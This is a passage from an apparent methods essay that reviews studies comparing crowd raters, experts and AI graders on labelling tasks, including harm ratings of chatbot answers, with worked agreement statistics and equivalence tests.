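They tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur:

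| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, raters in each city agreed fairly well among themselves but not at all with raters in the other city. The kappas calculated within each city don't show this disagreement. The two cities also agreed poorly on awe, but mainly because the ratings within each city were noisy. Averaging more raters would therefore improve agreement between the cities a good deal on awe, but not on contentment.

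Wong and colleagues suggest checking a crowd by having trusted annotators, such as medical experts, rate a random subset of the same items. A normalised agreement value near 1 between the two groups would indicate that the crowd works as an extension of the trusted group. If the crowd's internal kappa is much higher than the experts', the crowd may have colluded or the instructions may have oversimplified the task.

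The normalised cross-kappa is stricter than Spearman's corrected correlation in one respect, because it also penalises differences between the scores themselves when the two groups' scores are perfectly correlated. If all the experts scored the five incidents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and all the crowd raters scored them 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the corrected correlation would be 1 but the normalised cross-kappa would be 0.57. The paper that introduced it left confidence intervals and the effect of very rare categories for later work.

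### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Studies sometimes report that a crowd did "not differ significantly" from experts, but this may only mean that the study was small. Suppose two experts agree on 85% of 40 items, while the crowd agrees with an expert on 75% of another 40. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse to 7 points better. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the crowd could still be much worse. With the same percentages and 1,000 items in each comparison, the interval would run from 13.5 to 6.5 points worse, and the difference would be statistically significant.

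Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes an important difference until the data rule it out. The researchers first state a margin, say 5 percentage points, within which they would regard a difference as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the crowd is worse by at least 5 points and one of the hypothesis that it is better by at least that much. If they can reject both, they have shown equivalence within that margin. At the usual 5% significance level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. In the study with 40 items, the interval runs from −25 to +5, which extends far below −5, so the test fails. Even if both agreement rates came out at exactly 80%, each comparison would need about 350 items to pass.

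Someone who wants to replace experts may not mind if the crowd is better. In that case, the first of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, is enough.

The crowd that called everything safe missed every severe answer but was only one point short of perfect agreement, so it would pass a 5-point margin on overall agreement. The margin therefore has to apply to a quantity on which this crowd would fail, such as the share of severe answers caught.

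*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalence test to see whether an AI model could take a person's place in a group of raters. The researchers computed Krippendorff's alpha for the human group, replaced one person at a time with the model, and recomputed alpha on many random resamples of the items. The test showed equivalence for film ratings (p = 0.004). It failed to show equivalence for PolitiFact, a dataset built on fact-checks (p = 0.155), but that doesn't prove the model differed from people.

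This design is lenient when the group is large. In a complete set of ratings from m people, replacing one person changes 2/m of the pairs. With twenty raters, only a tenth of the pairs change, so alpha may hardly change even if the replacement rates badly.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that ends in a yes or no. They designed it for replacing human annotators with AI models, but a crowd average could be the candidate just as well. It works like this:

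1. At least three human annotators and the candidate label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers exclude one annotator. For each item, they measure how closely the candidate matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the excluded annotator does. For categories, this is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the squared distance from their scores.
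3. They count the share of items on which the candidate does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the candidate. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the candidate's share is larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. If so, the candidate wins against that annotator.
5. They repeat this for every annotator, with a correction that keeps the expected proportion of false wins among all wins to 5%.
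6. The candidate passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance, ε, reflects the money and effort that the candidate saves. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This makes economic sense, but it gives the candidate the most leeway where expertise is likely to matter most. They found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. They accept other values if researchers can justify them, and list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. On that basis, ratings of serious harm would call for an ε much smaller than 0.2.

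At least one of six AI models from 2024 passed the test on nine of the ten datasets, with some way of prompting it. Results varied within datasets. For pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The human annotators in that dataset were undergraduates, so passing showed only that a model could replace a student, not a dermatologist.

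A candidate can also pass this test while missing every rare harm. Suppose three experts all rate the same answer severe and the other 99 safe, while the candidate rates all 100 safe. The candidate does at least as well as each expert on 99% of the answers, and each expert does at least as well as the candidate on 100%. An allowance of 0.2 more than covers this gap, so the candidate beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one of their datasets, 89% of the items had a majority score of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed.

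To correct this, they weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is, so that severe and safe answers each get half the total weight. The candidate's share then drops to 50% and it fails. But half the weight now rests on a single answer, so by their formula the 100 answers carry only as much information as about four equally weighted ones, and the test set still needs plenty of severe items.

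A crowd average would have a legitimate advantage in this test because it contains little random error. But Calderon and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring candidate possible is one that always reproduces the annotators' majority label or mean score, including any errors the annotators share.

The paper also describes a version for studies with only one expert. It tests whether the candidate matches the expert better than individual non-experts do. The paper notes that a candidate can pass simply because the non-experts are weak. This is a very low bar for a crowd average, which would usually match the expert better than the crowd's individual members do.

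### More items or more raters?

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between many items with few raters each and few items with many raters each. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise work at Google on this choice in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers balance the number of items and raters per item well.

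The full study, *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), is a simulation. The researchers fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, then generated artificial ratings and two artificial models, one worse by design. They varied the number of items and raters to see when a test could distinguish the models.

The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the scoring method. When a model only had to match the majority label, one or two raters per item were usually best. Comparing the full spread of human answers with the model's mostly required between 40 and 240 raters per item. For DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the first method needed 1,000 ratings with one rater per conversation, while the second needed 500 ratings, with 80 raters for each of about six conversations.

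The figure of 1,000 ratings isn't a general rule. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a related simulation in which the minimum number of ratings needed for one scoring method ranged from 200 to 10,000 across seven datasets. Pandita and colleagues say they couldn't afford to confirm their results by collecting new ratings.

Both simulations test whether an experiment can separate two models, using the raters' own responses as the standard. Neither compares a crowd with experts, and the best way to divide ratings among answers may be quite different for that comparison. With a fixed number of ratings, more raters per answer means fewer answers, and extra raters can't make up for severe answers missing from the sample. If 1% of answers are severe, 1,000 ratings with one rater per answer cover about ten severe answers. With ten raters per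 answer, they cover 100 answers, with a 37% chance that none is severe. With 80 raters per answer, they cover only twelve, with an 89% chance that none is severe.

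## What did the studies that support crowd ratings find?

Much of the case for crowd ratings in language research rests on a 2008 paper, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to redo five simple labelling tasks that experts had already done. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

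| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in 100 news headlines | Correlation of 0.694 with experts | One expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are (30 pairs) | Correlation of 0.952 with published ratings | An earlier study of the same kind: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (800 pairs) | 89.7% match expert labels | Experts agree on 91% to 96% |
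| Decide which of two events came first (462 pairs) | 94% match expert labels | No expert figure for this version of the task |
| Choose the meaning of "president" (177 passages) | 99.4% match expert labels | Best computer program: 98% |

In the "president" task, the workers' majority label differed from the reference standard only once. In that case, the expert label wrongly gave the meaning as the head of a company in a sentence that began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". Nine out of ten workers rejected that label.

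So a crowd can expose an expert's slip, and an easy way to find such slips seems to be to look at items where a large majority contradicts the reference standard. But the vote alone isn't enough to tell who is wrong. If a pharmacist flagged the Paxlovid answer as dangerous and nine out of ten workers called it harmless, the vote would look just like the one about Egypt. Someone still has to check the item, though any reader of English could check the one about the Egyptian president.

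### How many experts are ten workers worth?

The emotion task allows the most careful comparison. Six experts had rated each headline from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was overall. These experts were the dataset's original raters, though it isn't obvious what makes someone an expert on the emotions in a headline. Snow and colleagues correlated each expert with the average of the other five, then correlated crowd averages with sets of five experts, so the crowd and the single expert were held to the same standard.

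On average, four workers were enough to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Anger, disgust and sadness needed only two workers, while joy needed seven and surprise needed nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match one expert.

The workers' average ratings correlated more closely with the experts' on fear (0.689) than on surprise (0.496). Fear still counts as a failure because the experts agreed with each other even more closely on it (0.711), and more than on any other emotion. Surprise counts as a success because the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.464.

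Snow and colleagues also reported that the experts agreed more closely with the reference standard when it included the workers' ratings. However, two averages in their table appear to be swapped. With the swap corrected, agreement rises only from 0.603 to 0.607.

Matching one expert is a low standard, because a project might be able to afford two. The paper gives no figure for two experts, but we can estimate it with the averaging formulas, assuming that the experts are equally reliable and make independent errors. If one expert correlates at 0.603 with the average of five others, the average of two should reach about 0.71. Ten workers reached 0.694, so they were worth about 1.8 experts.

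This figure varies a lot when calculated separately for each label. Ten workers are worth 0.9 experts on fear and 4.4 on anger, and the median across labels is 2.1. The calculation also counts any errors the experts share as correct.

Single workers' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.433 on average. Given the improvement from one worker to ten, the simple model of random and shared error suggests that hiring more workers would have raised the correlation further, but only to about 0.76 however many were hired. That is roughly what three experts would achieve. All 7,000 emotion ratings from the crowd cost only $2.

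The workers' ratings were also useful for training. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict emotions from the words in a headline. When the program was trained on one expert's ratings, its predictions correlated at 0.122 with the average of the other five experts' ratings, compared with 0.191 when it was trained on ten workers' ratings. Even with only one crowd rating per headline, it did better on five of the seven labels than when trained on a single expert's ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest that every individual, expert or not, has a bias, and that using ratings from many workers dilutes it.

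### Laypeople against fact-checkers

Judging whether a news story is true looks much harder than judging whether a headline is sad, because most of the evidence lies outside the text. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had professional fact-checkers and laypeople judge 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected as candidates for fact-checking. Three fact-checkers read each article and researched its central claim online. The 1,128 laypeople, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, though half of them also saw the publisher's web address. They spent an average of 36 seconds per article.

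Both groups rated each article on seven scales, such as how accurate and how trustworthy it was, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. They then drew many random crowds of different sizes, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When laypeople saw the publisher, the ratings of a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 0.65, so this is weak evidence that the crowd was equally good. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62. The paper concludes that a small crowd reading headlines can match fact-checkers who research the full article.

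The 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the mean of all three fact-checkers, whereas 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, so the two figures are not comparable. The mean contains less random error, which makes it easier to correlate with. The next table compares the crowd and the fact-checkers on the same basis. Allen and colleagues measured 0.58, 0.66 and 0.62, and the other values are estimates that assume the fact-checkers are equally reliable and make independent errors.

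| | Correlation with the mean of three fact-checkers | Correlation with one (other) fact-checker | Correlation with the fact-checkers' shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 laypeople | 0.58 (measured) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 22 laypeople | 0.66 (measured) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| One fact-checker | 0.72 | 0.62 (measured) | 0.79 |

The shared signal is the average that infinitely many such fact-checkers would give. In every column, 22 laypeople do worse than one fact-checker, and on these figures they are together equivalent to about two-thirds of one.

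The assumption that the fact-checkers were equally reliable is doubtful. The three correlations between pairs of fact-checkers averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so two of them must have agreed closely while the third often differed from both. The estimate of 0.57 follows from the measured correlations of 0.66 and 0.62 as long as the three fact-checkers' ratings varied by about the same amount. It doesn't require equal reliability or independent errors. The paper's supplement plots the crowd's average correlation with single fact-checkers, which can be used to check this estimate directly.

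A study's design can prevent this problem. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a machine translation study, collects ratings from three professional translators for each passage. It scores one translator against each of the other two separately and averages the results. A non-professional scored the same way against those two translators would be held to the same standard.

Allen and colleagues' result is still impressive, because 22 people who each spent half a minute on a headline did nearly as well as a professional who had researched the story. A ten-person crowd costs about $0.90 per article, by the paper's estimate. Crowd ratings may well be good enough for deciding which stories to show to fewer users, which is the use the researchers recommend.

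### Where the news crowd did well and badly

All three fact-checkers put 102 of the articles in the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure). On these, a crowd of 26 had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 for ranking true articles above untrue ones. On the other 105 articles, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.78. This gap is expected, because the right answer is clearer when the fact-checkers agree.

Sorting articles into true and untrue is harder than ranking them because it needs a cut-off. When Allen and colleagues chose the cut-off on some articles and tested it on others, the crowd correctly classified 82.6% of the articles on which three professionals had all reached the same verdict. That average doesn't show which articles the crowd got wrong, and a moderator would presumably care more about a false cancer cure than about a misquoted senator.

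Laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers about equally on political and non-political stories, although the paper says that the crowd performs particularly well on political news. The fact-checkers, however, agreed with each other less on political stories (0.56) than on non-political ones (0.69).

Laypeople who scored above the median on political knowledge, or on a test of reflective thinking, agreed more closely with the fact-checkers. A crowd of these people needed only about half as many members to reach the 0.62 benchmark, but at 26 members it was not significantly better than an ordinary crowd of the same size. We would expect this if they made fewer random errors but shared most of other laypeople's misconceptions.

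The result may not extend beyond these articles. The researchers removed 299 of the original 796 because the headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, and only 17 of the final 207 were about health. Allen and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't audit Facebook's selection and that the company might have supplied an easy set. But the crowd did substantially better on an older set of headlines that researchers had picked by hand, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than the usual test material.

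In *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research on crowds and misinformation and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2021 study.

Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* raises a more basic objection, which is that people write false stories to fool readers. No one was trying to fool the crowd in the example that defenders of crowds like to cite, Francis Galton's 1907 finding that visitors to a fair had, on average, guessed the weight of an ox very accurately. A good deception fools many readers in the same way, so their errors are shared. Allen and colleagues' crowd did well in spite of this, perhaps because much online misinformation isn't very well made.

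### Do crowds match experts on AI answers?

The evidence on chatbot answers is newer and more mixed. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system looks up documents and writes an answer that cites them. Its collection, CrowdRAG-25, contains answers written by people and by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For each of 1,352 pairs of answers, five crowd workers said which was better on seven criteria, such as coverage, coherence and overall quality.

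Agreement among the workers was poor at first, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Gienapp and colleagues estimated each worker's competence from the ratings alone and dropped roughly the weakest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. They then excluded the fifth of the pairs on which the workers had mostly failed to reach a majority, which raised alpha to 0.48. They consider the remaining labels reliable because earlier studies of similar tasks had reported comparable or lower agreement.

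Part of this improvement is automatic. The competence estimates depend on how well a worker agrees with the others, so removing low scorers is bound to raise agreement. It also raises accuracy if the majority is usually right, but a worker who notices something the others missed scores low too.

As an expert check, three of the researchers judged 30 of the hardest pairs. They didn't agree with each other either (alpha was 0.03), which suggests that the two answers in these pairs were about equally good. But nobody compared the crowd with experts on the pairs where the crowd did agree, which supply most of the usable labels. CrowdRAG-25 is therefore good evidence that crowds can give repeatable preferences between AI answers, but little evidence that those preferences match an expert's.

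The workers also did not judge whether the answers were factually correct. Gienapp and colleagues left this criterion out because it requires comparing each answer with its sources in detail. Their "topical correctness" criterion asked only which answer responded better to the question.

When workers scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, alpha was only 0.21 even after the weakest workers had been removed, about half the figure for comparisons. It seems to be much easier to judge which of two answers is better than to judge how good one answer is, and this probably applies more widely. But incident databases and safety labels usually need ratings of single items.

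Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared laypeople with experts directly, on replies from GPT-5.6 to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. Two raters with clinical training and about three laypeople per reply looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- Soothing means comforting the user.
- Reframing means offering another way to see the situation.
- Endorsing means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame.

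Endorsing can be kind and appropriate, but it can also strengthen a mistaken grievance. On the 60 replies that both experts rated, the results were as follows (agreement is weighted kappa):

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay average and expert average | Cases found by the lay majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% |
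| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% |

By the usual test, laypeople match experts at identifying endorsing but not the other two behaviours. They pass on endorsing only because the experts agreed so little with each other. Endorsing was the behaviour laypeople were worst at finding, and the lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases that both experts had identified.

The comparison also shares the fact-checking study's flaw, because it sets agreement with an average against agreement between individuals. If we treat the kappas as correlations, the lay average would agree with a single expert at only about 0.34. Chi and colleagues warn about this mismatch when they report how well AI judges agreed with the expert average. All these figures are rough because there were only 60 replies. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

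An earlier study of empathy, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), had an even less favourable result, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Because these errors nearly always went in the same direction, a larger crowd would not have fixed them.

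The strongest recent support comes from ratings of human-written text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested AI classifiers against crowd labels of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. An expert who hadn't seen the crowd's labels re-rated 120 comments and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (a kappa of 0.73). Where the crowd had been unanimous, agreement rose to 96.3%.

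The design of the questions probably helped. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked for one overall judgement, and agreement among the workers was very low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). They then split the task into two yes-or-no questions, asking whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With these questions, alpha among the workers was 0.43 to 0.49. The study had only one expert, so it can't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more often than the crowd did.

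Other recent comparisons were unfavourable to crowd raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers agreed with the study's own human coders consistently less than those coders agreed with each other. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), raters who had met stricter qualification requirements marked 3.34 errors per passage of machine translation, compared with 0.65 in an earlier evaluation with a nearly identical procedure. The better-qualified raters also spent about two and a half minutes on each passage, while the earlier raters spent 34 seconds, so the difference may be due to care as much as to skill.

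### Selecting workers who agree

If ordinary crowds are too noisy, an obvious remedy is to recruit better workers. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried this for ratings of text summaries. They put 200 Mechanical Turk workers through two stages:

1. The workers received training on six criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to the article, and then took a test that the researchers had marked in advance. To catch people who weren't reading, the test included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers. Only 26 workers passed.
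2. Those 26 could go on to rate 40 summaries for how well they captured the most important information, which took about an hour. Twelve finished.

The twelve workers agreed well with each other. Their best-matched pair had a kappa of 0.55, while the best-matched pair among three researchers doing the same task had only 0.27. The comparison slightly favours the workers, because twelve people form 66 pairs and three people form only three, so the workers had more chances to produce a pair with high agreement.

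A later task provides a fairer comparison. Eight of the twelve workers rated how much information pairs of summaries had in common, and their alpha was 0.53. Experts who rated a sample of the same material had an alpha of 0.52, and unselected workers had an alpha of 0.08. So the selection procedure produced a crowd about as consistent as the experts.

It is much less clear whether the selected workers were right. On a random sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their median rating and the experts' was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with both strong disagreement and fairly good agreement, so Zhang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion.

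Two details make the low figure more worrying than the interval alone suggests. Ratings from a separate group of vetted workers, recruited through CloudResearch, correlated significantly with the first group's ratings but at only 0.08 with the experts'. Ratings from GPT-4, now a very old model, correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' ratings can't have been mere noise. Both groups of workers may have understood the task in the same way, but differently from the experts. If so, selecting workers for agreement would have made the crowd's ratings more consistent without bringing them any closer to the experts'.

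### What the successful tasks have in common

The crowds did best when workers needed little more than the item itself and common knowledge to judge it. Any fluent reader can tell which meaning of "president" a sentence uses, or whether a comment about refugees is hostile. Snow and colleagues chose their five tasks partly because they expected non-experts to be able to learn them, so their results don't show how crowds do on tasks that non-experts can't learn from a short description.

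Researchers also made the tasks easier before giving them to a crowd, which is good practice but limits what the results show. In the event-ordering task, the original experts had chosen among fourteen relations, which Snow and colleagues cut to "before" and "after". Hakimi and colleagues divided a difficult judgement into two simple ones. Gienapp and colleagues left out the criterion that required checking sources. Researchers may be able to simplify harm ratings in similar ways, for example by asking whether an answer recommends taking two drugs together, but someone must then know which pairs of drugs are dangerous.

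Most of these studies also scored the crowd on its average performance across all items, so a mistake on one item counted about as much as a mistake on any other. That works well for rating emotions in headlines but poorly for rating harm when a few items matter far more than the rest. Chi and colleagues counted missed cases, which is closer to what a safety test should measure, and their lay raters looked weakest on that count.

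The fact-checking study is a partial exception, because a headline rarely contains the evidence needed to check it. The laypeople had to rely on clues that a story might be false, such as an implausible claim, a sensational tone or a disreputable publisher. Showing the web address, which helps identify the publisher, raised the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. The false answer about Paxlovid and verapamil had none of these clues. It was plausible and calmly worded, and it came from the same chatbot that answered many other questions correctly.

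## Do experts agree enough to serve as the standard?

Comparing a crowd with experts makes sense only if the experts' ratings are a sound standard, and for some of the most dangerous AI answers they may not be. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

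The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together. They then worked separately, without knowing which model had written which answer, and scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. These included the severity of harm, the likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", which covered whether an answer made the AI's limits clear and recommended professional help when necessary.

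The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist was 0.087 for boundaries, 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.295 for active listening, the highest of any factor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to only 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

They disagreed most about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where their scores deviated by 0.57 to 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. (The paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm ahead of every other category, but in its table hallucinations come marginally first.)

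### What the psychiatrists were looking for

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was otherwise generous. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe answer could still fail if it was cold. Psychiatrist C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores overall.

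The clearest disagreement was over boundaries. C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a matter of principle and that better measurement can't remove it.

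This is convincing for boundaries but less convincing for harm. C's average harm scores were the highest of the three (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), which the paper interprets as C seeing the most danger. But a 5 in the paper's rubric means no foreseeable harm. Unless C also misread the scale, C was strict about boundaries and empathy but saw the least danger.

The three psychiatrists' average severity scores were between 3.94 and 4.73, so they considered most answers fairly safe. Such a narrow range lowers the ICC.

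Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four factors, including boundaries (−0.203). The paper takes this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1.

### Why physicians reached 95.5%

Specialists seem to agree far better in *First, do NOHARM*. Its researchers took 100 cases from real requests by doctors for specialist advice and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action, and their ratings were concordant 95.5% of the time. The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects agreement:

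| | Jafari and colleagues | *First, do NOHARM* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How good and how safe is this whole answer? | Do the benefits of this one action outweigh its harms for this patient? |
| Items | AI answers, most of which scored as fairly safe | Deliberate mix of appropriate and inappropriate actions |
| Scale | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | One scale from 1 to 9 |
| Instructions | Practice session and written descriptions of each score | Rate medical harm to the patient only, and ignore costs |
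| Measure of agreement | Share of variation that comes from differences between answers | Share of actions whose three scores fall within a 3-point range |

Physicians could count as concordant while disagreeing about how much harm leaving out an action would cause. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 are all concordant, but they mean mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. In practice, 84% of the ratings were identical or nearly so. Three people choosing scores at random would be concordant 19% of the time. The 95.5% figure also covers only actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate, and leaves out the uncertain ones.

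By the same rule, a 4 from psychiatrist A and a 2 from psychiatrist C would count as concordant. The rule would be too lax for a five-point scale, but the example shows that the two headline figures measure very different things.

The mix of items would probably also give the physicians a high ICC. Suppose they picked scores at random from 7, 8 and 9 for every appropriate action and from 1, 2 and 3 for every inappropriate one. With equal numbers of both, the ICC would be 0.93, even though it would be zero for the appropriate actions alone.

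The researchers also kept a case only if all the specialists who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations, and they added details where necessary. This is sensible for a test set, but it removes cases on which specialists disagree. The 95.5% therefore doesn't measure how often specialists agree about ordinary patients.

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, it was downgraded one level. This rule prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the severity ratings, but it also overrules a physician who recognises a danger that the other two missed.

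*First, do NOHARM* also claims that an AI grader can substitute for physicians. The grader agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. These labels recorded whether an answer contained a given action, which is much easier to judge than how much harm the action would do.

### The falling bar

The less experts agree with each other, the easier it is for a crowd to agree with an expert as well as another expert does. Suppose the experts make independent errors around a common signal. If two experts correlate at 0.20, each correlates with the signal at √0.20 ≈ 0.45. A crowd average that correlates with the signal at c will then correlate with one expert at c × 0.45. To match the experts' 0.20, c has to be 0.45, which means the crowd average shares only 20% of its variance (0.45²) with the signal. If the experts correlated at 0.80, it would have to share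 80%.

A crowd that just clears the lower bar would be of little use for finding dangerous answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, the 100 answers out of 1,000 that the crowd rates most harmful would include only about 29 of the 100 worst according to the common signal. One expert would do no better, so a safety team shouldn't rely on either, even though the crowd would be as good as the expert.

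The next table applies this reasoning to the psychiatrists. It treats their ICCs as correlations, which is rough because differences in strictness also lower the ICC. The last column uses the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | Variance a crowd must share with the common signal | Psychiatrists needed for an average with an ICC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 9% | 42 |
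| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 16% | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 19% | 18 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 30% | 10 |

The bar a crowd must meet to replace a psychiatrist is lowest for boundaries and the two harm factors, which a safety team would presumably care about most. It is higher for active listening, for example, than for severity of harm.

Agreement between experts can even fall below zero. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated the overall quality of 21 AI-written analyses of lung cancer data. Their ICC was −0.15, which is lower than random scoring would be expected to produce, yet their scores differed by only 0.67 points on average on a seven-point scale. As with the psychiatrists' harm scores, a narrow range of quality can explain much of the low ICC, and with so few analyses the estimate is very uncertain.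 Yao and colleagues rightly treat their results as exploratory.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides a larger example, in which three doctoral students and 13 AI models labelled texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the weakest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. On these harder tasks, every one of these models therefore agreed with the students more than the students agreed with each other, although the models generally agreed with the students less than on the first seven tasks.

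### Who counts as an expert?

Psychiatrists are clearly experts on suicide risk, but many studies of AI define "expert" more loosely. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines a responsible AI expert as someone who has taken one graduate course on the subject or written one peer-reviewed paper about it. Seven of the eight experts who checked the study's scenarios were students, and the other was an assistant professor.

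An even quicker way to find experts is to filter workers on a recruitment site by what they say about themselves. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, compared Prolific workers who had declared skills in "English language" with workers who had not. The workers judged whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, an unspecified person or a particular person. The self-declared experts were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%.

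Hartmann also recruited seven students locally for their good results in linguistics, and they scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. With so few students, their lead over the online workers was not statistically significant. Hartmann suspects that the workers didn't understand "English language" to mean linguistics, which seems right. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of linguistic training, but it does show that the filter failed to find people who had it. A study that used such self-declared experts as its reference standard would be comparing one crowd with another, and the crowd being tested would have a good chance of meeting that standard.

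Researchers have used similar filters to choose people to rate AI risk. Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, asked GPT-4 to sort 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. To check the results, they recruited nine Prolific workers who had listed their job function as "legal" and regularly used AI. *ExploreGen* (2024) describes much the same filter and calls the people it selects "compliance experts".

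Three of the nine workers checked each use, and all three agreed on 48% of the uses. Their majority vote matched GPT-4's classification on 92.75%, but the survey showed workers that classification and asked whether they agreed, which probably encouraged them to accept it.

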